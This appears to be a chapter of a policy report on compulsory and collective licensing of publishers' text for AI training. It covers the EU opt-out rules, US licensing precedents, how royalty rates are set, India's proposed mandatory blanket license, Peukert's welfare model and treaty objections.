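The second part of Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* discusses a "double opt-out" problem that European law also creates. A publisher that wants to be paid must first opt out of the exception for text and data mining. An extended license could then cover its work anyway, and the publisher would have to opt out again to refuse or negotiate for itself. The extended license is supposed to help small publishers that never opted out of the exception, but they would get nothing because developers can already mine their work for free.

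The mining opt-out isn't reliable either. Wolters Kluwer notes that it has no standard format and that courts in Germany, the Netherlands and Hungary have disagreed about what counts as a valid one. In March 2026 the European Parliament called for voluntary collective licenses in each sector. It also wanted courts to presume infringement when a developer fails to disclose what it trained on, unless the developer can prove otherwise. That presumption could raise the price more than the licenses would, because publishers would no longer have to prove that such a developer had copied their articles.

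The United States came close to something like an extended license in the Google Books dispute. Google had scanned millions of books without permission, and authors and publishers sued. Under their proposed settlement, Google would have paid $60 per book and sold subscriptions to all the books whose owners didn't opt out. Owners would have received 63% of the revenue through a new registry. According to Samuelson, the court rejected the settlement and Google later won on fair use, so the owners lost both the registry and their bargaining position. When the Copyright Office proposed a collective license with a similar aim, an overwhelming majority of responses were negative.

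## Would a compulsory license do better?

A compulsory license would raise the price paid to publishers that can't sue and could lower it for those that can. It would also spare developers thousands of separate negotiations. But officials would have to choose a rate, and the obvious evidence to use is the prices in existing contracts, which the threat of scraping already affects. India has proposed such a license for AI training, but the plan seems to have stalled.

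### When is an official rate a ceiling, and when is it a floor?

Under a compulsory license, the disagreement point is that the developer uses the text and pays the official rate.

In the running example, a license costs 30 from a publisher that can sue and 10 from one that can't, in thousands of dollars. Suppose a law sets a rate of 20, entitles the developer to the same text that a negotiated license would supply, and makes sure developers pay. The developer won't pay either publisher more than 20, because it can always get the text for that. Neither publisher will accept less, because the text is worth 100 to the developer, which would use it and pay the rate even without a deal. Both prices become 20, so the publisher that can sue loses 10 and the one that can't gains 10.

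A compulsory license rate sets a minimum price only if the law punishes developers that use text without paying. If nobody checks for unpaid use, a developer can pay the official rate to publishers that threaten to sue and keep scraping text from those that can't. The rate then lowers payments to the publishers that can sue without raising payments to the rest. A right to opt out prevents that reduction, because a publisher that expects to do better in court can leave the system.

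| Rule | Price for a publisher that can sue | Price for a publisher that can't sue |
|---|---|---|
| No compulsory license | 30 | 10 |
| Rate of 20, enforced | 20 | 20 |
| Rate of 20, not enforced | 20 | 10 |
| Rate of 20, enforced, with a right to opt out | 30 | 20 |

Higher license rates need stricter enforcement. Scraped text is worth 80 to the developer and licensed text is worth 100. At a rate of 20, the developer does equally well either way, so even a small risk of a fine would persuade it to pay. At a rate of 40, it would be 20 better off scraping. If the authorities caught one offender in ten, the fine would have to exceed 200, or five times the rate, to deter scraping.

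The ceiling also applies only to what the license covers. Suppose the law gives the developer permission but doesn't make the publisher hand over clean files. A developer that pays 20 and relies on its scraped copy is left with 60. Clean files would add 20 to the text's value, and the two sides would split that gain, bringing the total price to 30. Both publishers can get this price, so the one that can sue loses nothing. For a publisher, such a license works like a free lawsuit that it is certain to win.

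### Three American precedents

Congress created its first compulsory license in 1909, for recorded music. In 1908 the Supreme Court had ruled that a piano roll, the perforated paper that operates a player piano, was not a copy of the song, so its maker owed the songwriter nothing. Congress then gave songwriters a right over recordings. But one piano company had already signed exclusive contracts with many music publishers, and lawmakers feared a monopoly. So they let anyone record a song for two cents a copy once the songwriter had allowed a first recording.

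The rate stayed at two cents until 1978, while consumer prices rose more than sixfold. Record companies commonly paid singers who wrote their own songs only 75% of the official rate, and a singer who insisted on the full rate risked losing the contract. A local newspaper could face the same pressure if the law let it accept less than the official rate and developers could easily do without its articles.

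Congress extended compulsory licensing to cable television in 1976, after the Supreme Court had ruled twice that cable systems owed nothing for relaying broadcast programs. The law made cable systems pay a share of their subscription revenue to the owners of the programs, who have sometimes argued for more than a decade over how to divide a single year's money among themselves.

In the 1990s Congress created a similar license for digital radio. An internet station whose listeners can't choose the next song may play any recording at the official rate. Half the money goes to the owner of the recording, usually a record company, and half to the performers. Spotify lets its listeners choose, so it has to negotiate with the record companies.

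In all three cases, users had previously owed these owners nothing, so even a low rate was an improvement. Small publishers that get nothing from AI developers are in much the same position, but News Corp already has large contracts. The precedents are therefore weak evidence of whether a compulsory license would hurt the largest publishers.

### How do officials choose a rate?

Three judges on the U.S. Copyright Royalty Board set the rates for digital radio, usually for five years at a time. By law, they must find the rate that a willing buyer and a willing seller would have agreed on without a compulsory license.

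The judges usually begin with real contracts for something similar and then adjust the price. For internet radio, they have looked at what on-demand services such as Spotify pay, since those services have to negotiate. For the 2016 to 2020 rates, they took 12% off one such benchmark because they reasoned that a service needs the catalogs of all the largest record companies, so those companies hardly have to compete on price.

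Economists also present bargaining models to the judges, including Nash's. Joshua Gans, whose model of AI training assumes that negotiation is impossible, testified for music publishers in 2017. Carl Shapiro, who wrote the patent royalty formula, has testified for the internet radio company Pandora. Both sides in these hearings have used the Shapley value, which divides a joint gain among several parties according to what each adds.

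Suppose either of the two newspapers that cover the same city has text worth 80 to a developer, and both together are worth 100. The Shapley value is what each party would receive on average if the developer and the two newspapers entered a room in random order and each received whatever it added to the value of those already there. A newspaper adds 80 if only the developer is in the room, 20 if it arrives last, and nothing if the developer hasn't arrived yet. Averaged over the six possible orders, each newspaper gets 20.

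The newspapers therefore receive 40 in total, compared with 20 when they negotiate separately and 50 when they negotiate together. The judges' choice between models would double or halve the publishers' income, even if the judges thought of it as a technical choice.

### Why existing AI contracts are a poor guide

Suppose officials find prices of 30 and 10 in the contracts that developers have signed, and set the compulsory rate at the average, 20. The threat of scraping lowered those prices, so it would lower the legal rate too. To undo that effect, lawmakers would have to set the rate at 55, a price that appears in none of the contracts.

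The willing-buyer test doesn't specify what officials should assume the buyer could do without a license. A developer that can't use the text without permission would pay 55. One that can scrape it and face a lawsuit would pay 30, and one with a lawful right to scrape it would pay 10. American courts are still deciding which of these cases applies. Lawmakers would have to tell the officials which to assume, and that instruction could affect the rate more than any evidence at the hearing.

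The problem gets worse after the rate takes effect. Once developers can use any text for 20, no new contract for the same rights will exceed 20. At the next review, officials will find a market price of 20 or less, which will seem to confirm their rate. The Copyright Royalty Board can partly avoid this by looking at on-demand music, which has no compulsory license for recordings. Officials who set a rate for all AI training would have no comparable market to look at.

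They could look for contracts that scraping affects less, such as licenses for databases that were never on the open web. Those prices would still need large adjustments, because specialized databases differ from newspaper archives. They could instead base the rate on what it costs to keep a publisher writing. That would avoid the circularity, but it is a different standard, and it might give the publisher much less than its text is worth to developers.

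### India's mandatory license

India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) proposed the most ambitious plan, a mandatory blanket license, in December 2025. Its working paper, *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), first considers direct licensing, an exception for text and data mining, and collective licensing.

Under a compulsory license, developers could train on any copyrighted work they could lawfully access, and owners couldn't opt out. According to the European Commission's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025), a developer would pay a fixed percentage of its global gross revenue once it began selling its AI product. A single nonprofit body would collect and distribute the money, including to owners who don't belong to a copyright society. Developers would also have to disclose the datasets they used, which would make payment easier to enforce.

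A government-appointed committee would set the percentage, and courts could review it, according to BestMediaInfo's *Govt AI panel backs blanket copyright license and royalties for GenAI training*. Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025) notes that owners would have to register their works to get paid. The plan also includes royalties for past use, according to BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India*.

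Charging a share of revenue spares start-ups a fixed fee, but charging a share of global revenue is risky. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion worldwide, including $200 million in India. A rate of 1% would cost it $100 million, or half of its Indian revenue, and it might leave, much as Meta dropped news in Canada. If ten countries copied the rule at the same rate, the developer would owe 10% of its worldwide revenue. A charge on Indian revenue alone would raise less money but give developers much less reason to leave.

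The requirement of lawful access might leave publishers some bargaining power. A newspaper with an effective paywall could presumably still charge a developer for access, even though it couldn't forbid training afterwards. A newspaper with an open website would receive only its share of the pool.

The Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research center, objects in its *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* (2026) that a single official body can't find the right price as a market would. It also doubts that the money would reach creators, citing a labor welfare fund in which 52 billion rupees had been collected but not paid out. This worry is reasonable because small publishers would be the most likely to miss the registration requirement.

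The plan has made little visible progress. The committee behind it said in December 2025 that a second paper would follow in two months. The committee had still not prepared that paper in October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

An Indian court has strengthened developers' position. In July 2026, Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused to stop OpenAI from using the news agency ANI's articles while ANI's lawsuit continued. He provisionally found that the training was fair dealing, the Indian counterpart of fair use, and said that developing a language model would not be economically viable if it required licenses from many sources. Thyagarajan notes in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the ruling doesn't establish that developers can never need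 a license.

The judge's concern about many separate licenses is also the best argument for a single compulsory one. But his ruling probably makes a compulsory license harder to enact, because developers that expect to win in court have little to gain from a law that makes them pay. Publishers that expect to lose would now welcome almost any rate.

### What would the best rate be?

Christian Peukert, one of the economists who studied the Unsplash photographers, built a model of compulsory licensing for the European Parliament. Peukert (2025), in *The economics of copyright and AI*, assumes that AI is worth more to its users when developers can train on a larger share of existing works and when new works keep arriving. Specifically, users' willingness to pay is:

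A = σ<sup>γ</sup> × D × μ<sup>m</sup>

Here D is the stock of existing works and σ is the share of them that developers can use. The exponent γ determines how much missing works matter. μ is the flow of new works as a fraction of what is needed to keep the stock up to date, and it can't exceed 1. The exponent m determines how much freshness matters.

Without payment, creators in the model produce about 21% fewer new works, a figure that Peukert takes from the Unsplash study. A royalty on AI sales can pay creators to produce the missing works. The best royalty is just large enough to do that, because anything more only makes AI more expensive. The table gives his estimates of the total annual gains to users, AI companies and creators, based on American data.

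| Rule | Total gains per year |
|---|---|
| Compulsory license at the best rate | $98.8 billion |
| Voluntary licenses, with equal bargaining power | $84.6 billion |
| Free training, no opt-out | $79.8 billion |
| Free training, with an opt-out | $73.9 billion |
| Voluntary licenses, with all the bargaining power on the creators' side | $63.6 billion |

Publishers would not necessarily prefer the compulsory license, even though it does better. Under it, creators receive about $2.2 billion but spend nearly all of that on the additional works, leaving a net gain of $3 million. With voluntary licenses and equal bargaining power, they would net $32.2 billion.

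In the voluntary market that Peukert models, creators earn about 25 times as much as AI companies keep, because no developer can use a work without its owner's consent. In the real market, by contrast, developers scrape works and most publishers get no payment, so the outcome is probably closer to free training. If so, the relevant gain from a compulsory license in Peukert's model is $19 billion rather than $14.2 billion.

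Peukert calls the best royalty modest, and it is small compared with the $96.7 billion that users gain, but it takes roughly half of AI companies' sales. He puts administrative costs at $243 million, or 10% of royalties, which implies royalties of about $2.4 billion, while AI companies keep $2.3 billion. Users bear nearly all of the royalty because competition in the model forces AI companies to price close to cost. AI companies' sales have grown a great deal since the period his data cover, so the same sum would now be a much smaller share.

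In Peukert's model, setting the royalty too low does far more damage than setting it too high. Too low a royalty leads to fewer new works, which makes AI less useful to everyone, whereas too high a royalty makes AI more expensive, but most users still buy it. A royalty of 41% of sales instead of 51% would reduce total gains by about $7 billion a year, while one of 61% would reduce them by less than $0.2 billion. Peukert therefore advises regulators to err slightly on the high side.

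Several of the model's assumptions favor compulsory licensing. Peukert sets γ at 2.88, so losing 10% of existing works makes AI about 26% less valuable. He based that value on how images in a large dataset are spread across subjects, not on model performance. Fan and colleagues' finding that opt-outs barely affect general knowledge suggests a smaller γ, which would make opt-outs and voluntary licenses much less harmful.

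The cost of new work is even less certain. Peukert uses $1.64 per work, based on an estimate of what a song costs to produce, but works in the model are abstract units that don't correspond to songs or articles. If new works cost ten times as much, the royalty would have to take about 93% of AI sales to pay for them, and total gains would be about $75 billion, less than with free training. Peukert says his numbers illustrate how the model works and aren't policy advice, and he has put a version online where anyone can change the assumptions.

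His more durable point is that paying for new work differs from paying for old work, because a royalty cannot increase the number of articles a newspaper published in 1995. He suggests that a compulsory license could cover only future works and leave disputes about existing ones to the courts. India's plan, by contrast, would also charge for past use.

The European Parliament has not followed his advice, preferring voluntary collective licenses.

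### Two licenses for special cases

Kristelia García, a law professor, would use a compulsory license mainly to discourage exclusive deals. She worries that large AI companies will buy up the best text and lock out start-ups. Under her proposal, a publisher could license its text exclusively for a limited time, perhaps six months. After that, any developer could use the text at an official rate, which a body such as the Copyright Royalty Board could set.

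She would deliberately set that rate somewhat below what the publisher could negotiate in a well-functioning market. Legal scholars call this a penalty default, a rule meant to be unattractive so that people will make their own arrangements. A publisher can avoid the rule by not signing exclusive deals.

Suppose three developers would each pay 30 a year for an ordinary license, and the largest would pay another 70 to be the only licensee. The publisher earns 100 from an exclusive deal and 90 from three ordinary ones, so it chooses exclusivity. Under García's rule, the largest developer gets only half a year of exclusivity, so it offers 65. Its two rivals then each pay 10 for the other half, at an official rate of 20 a year. The publisher would now earn 85 from the exclusive deal, so it signs three ordinary licenses instead.

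The official rate only has to be low enough to make exclusivity unattractive. It doesn't have to be exactly right, because nobody is supposed to use it. This is an advantage over India's plan, where an error in the rate affects every publisher.

However, exclusive deals don't seem to be the main problem. García cites News Corp's contract with OpenAI as an example, but News Corp and the Associated Press have each licensed content to several AI companies. Her license would also not help a publisher that no developer has offered to pay, since only an exclusive deal triggers it.

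Fagan proposes more direct help for those publishers. Text that passes his three-part test would fall under a standard license, which owners could leave at any time. He thinks a universal compulsory license would take away too much control and could discourage distinctive work if officials set the wrong price.

Fagan's license would pay a site enough to stay open, based on what it spends on hosting, storage, moderation and basic staff. Suppose a technical forum costs $30,000 a year to run and earns $25,000 from advertising. Five developers paying $1,000 each would cover the shortfall. Officials could estimate those costs without knowing what the forum's text adds to a model, so they would avoid the circularity of copying existing contracts. Fagan adds that if officials can't find a reliable price, they shouldn't create the license.

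The accounting needed to divide small sums among many sites could use up the money. Fagan suggests that a fund could hold a lottery among eligible sites instead of calculating each one's share. A fund with $1 million and 10,000 eligible sites could pay $10,000 to 100 of them each year, instead of paying every site $100. That would reduce accounting costs, but a site that needs $5,000 every year to stay open can't rely on a 1% chance of winning.

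A more basic weakness of Fagan's license is that he wants to leave fair use as it is, so a developer that can lawfully scrape the forum has no legal reason to pay. The forum's bargaining power would come from its ability to close or to block crawlers. The license would lower the cost of making a deal, but developers might still not negotiate.

### Objections and replies

Many publishers object to losing the right to refuse. A medical publisher might not want its articles in a chatbot that gives careless advice, whatever the fee. AI developers wouldn't need consent from people like the Unsplash photographers under a compulsory license either.

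Peukert replies that owners who withdraw their work don't consider the harm to AI users, who get a less representative model. This is a good argument against letting millions of owners opt out, but a weaker one against any single refusal. If Sag is right that one publisher's text adds almost nothing to a large model, then one publisher's refusal barely harms society. A law could let owners opt out and remove that right only if so many used it that models got noticeably worse.

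International law may also be an obstacle to a compulsory license. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, allows exceptions to the reproduction right only if they pass a three-step test. An exception must apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests.

A compulsory license for all AI training might be too broad to count as a special case under the Berne Convention's three-step test. It might also conflict with normal exploitation of the works, now that publishers regularly sell training rights. Paying rightsholders can keep the harm to their interests from being unreasonable, which the test also requires. The diplomats who drafted the test in 1967 gave the example of companies that make many photocopies, which a country might allow if the companies pay. But payment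 doesn't obviously resolve a conflict with normal exploitation. The older American compulsory licenses for recorded songs and cable television are easier to defend, because the convention has separate provisions for music recordings and broadcasts.

The treaty also bars countries from making authors complete formalities before they can exercise their rights. India's registration rule could therefore conflict with the treaty if it denied payment to foreign publishers that hadn't registered. Since the treaty protects foreign works, a country could still impose the license on its own publishers, but developers would then need separate permission to use foreign text.

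A country that breaks these rules may face little penalty. In 2000 a World Trade Organization panel found that the United States had failed a version of the three-step test by letting many bars and restaurants play broadcast music for free. The United States paid $3.3 million in compensation to cover three years and never repealed the exemption.

Developers could also avoid a charge on copying by training abroad, as they can to avoid British copyright claims. A charge on sales to local customers is harder to escape, but officials would have to decide how much a foreign developer owes for a model trained on works from everywhere. If every country charged for all the works used to train the model, the developer would pay for the same article many times.

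Publishers and record companies generally oppose compulsory licenses. Padilla and Prasad defend negotiated prices, but the recording industry commissioned their paper. Record companies have good reason to fear an official rate. SiriusXM, a satellite radio company with a compulsory license, pays 15.5% of its music revenue for recordings, while Spotify, which has to negotiate, has paid record companies about half of its revenue. The license doesn't explain the whole gap, because Spotify's listeners can play any song on demand and so have less reason to buy recordings.

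The U.S. Copyright Office also recommended in 2025 that the government let voluntary licensing develop before intervening. Waiting suits publishers that already have deals. A small newspaper that has never had an offer would lose nothing under an enforced rate of 20, but the publishers with the most influence over copyright law can usually get 30.
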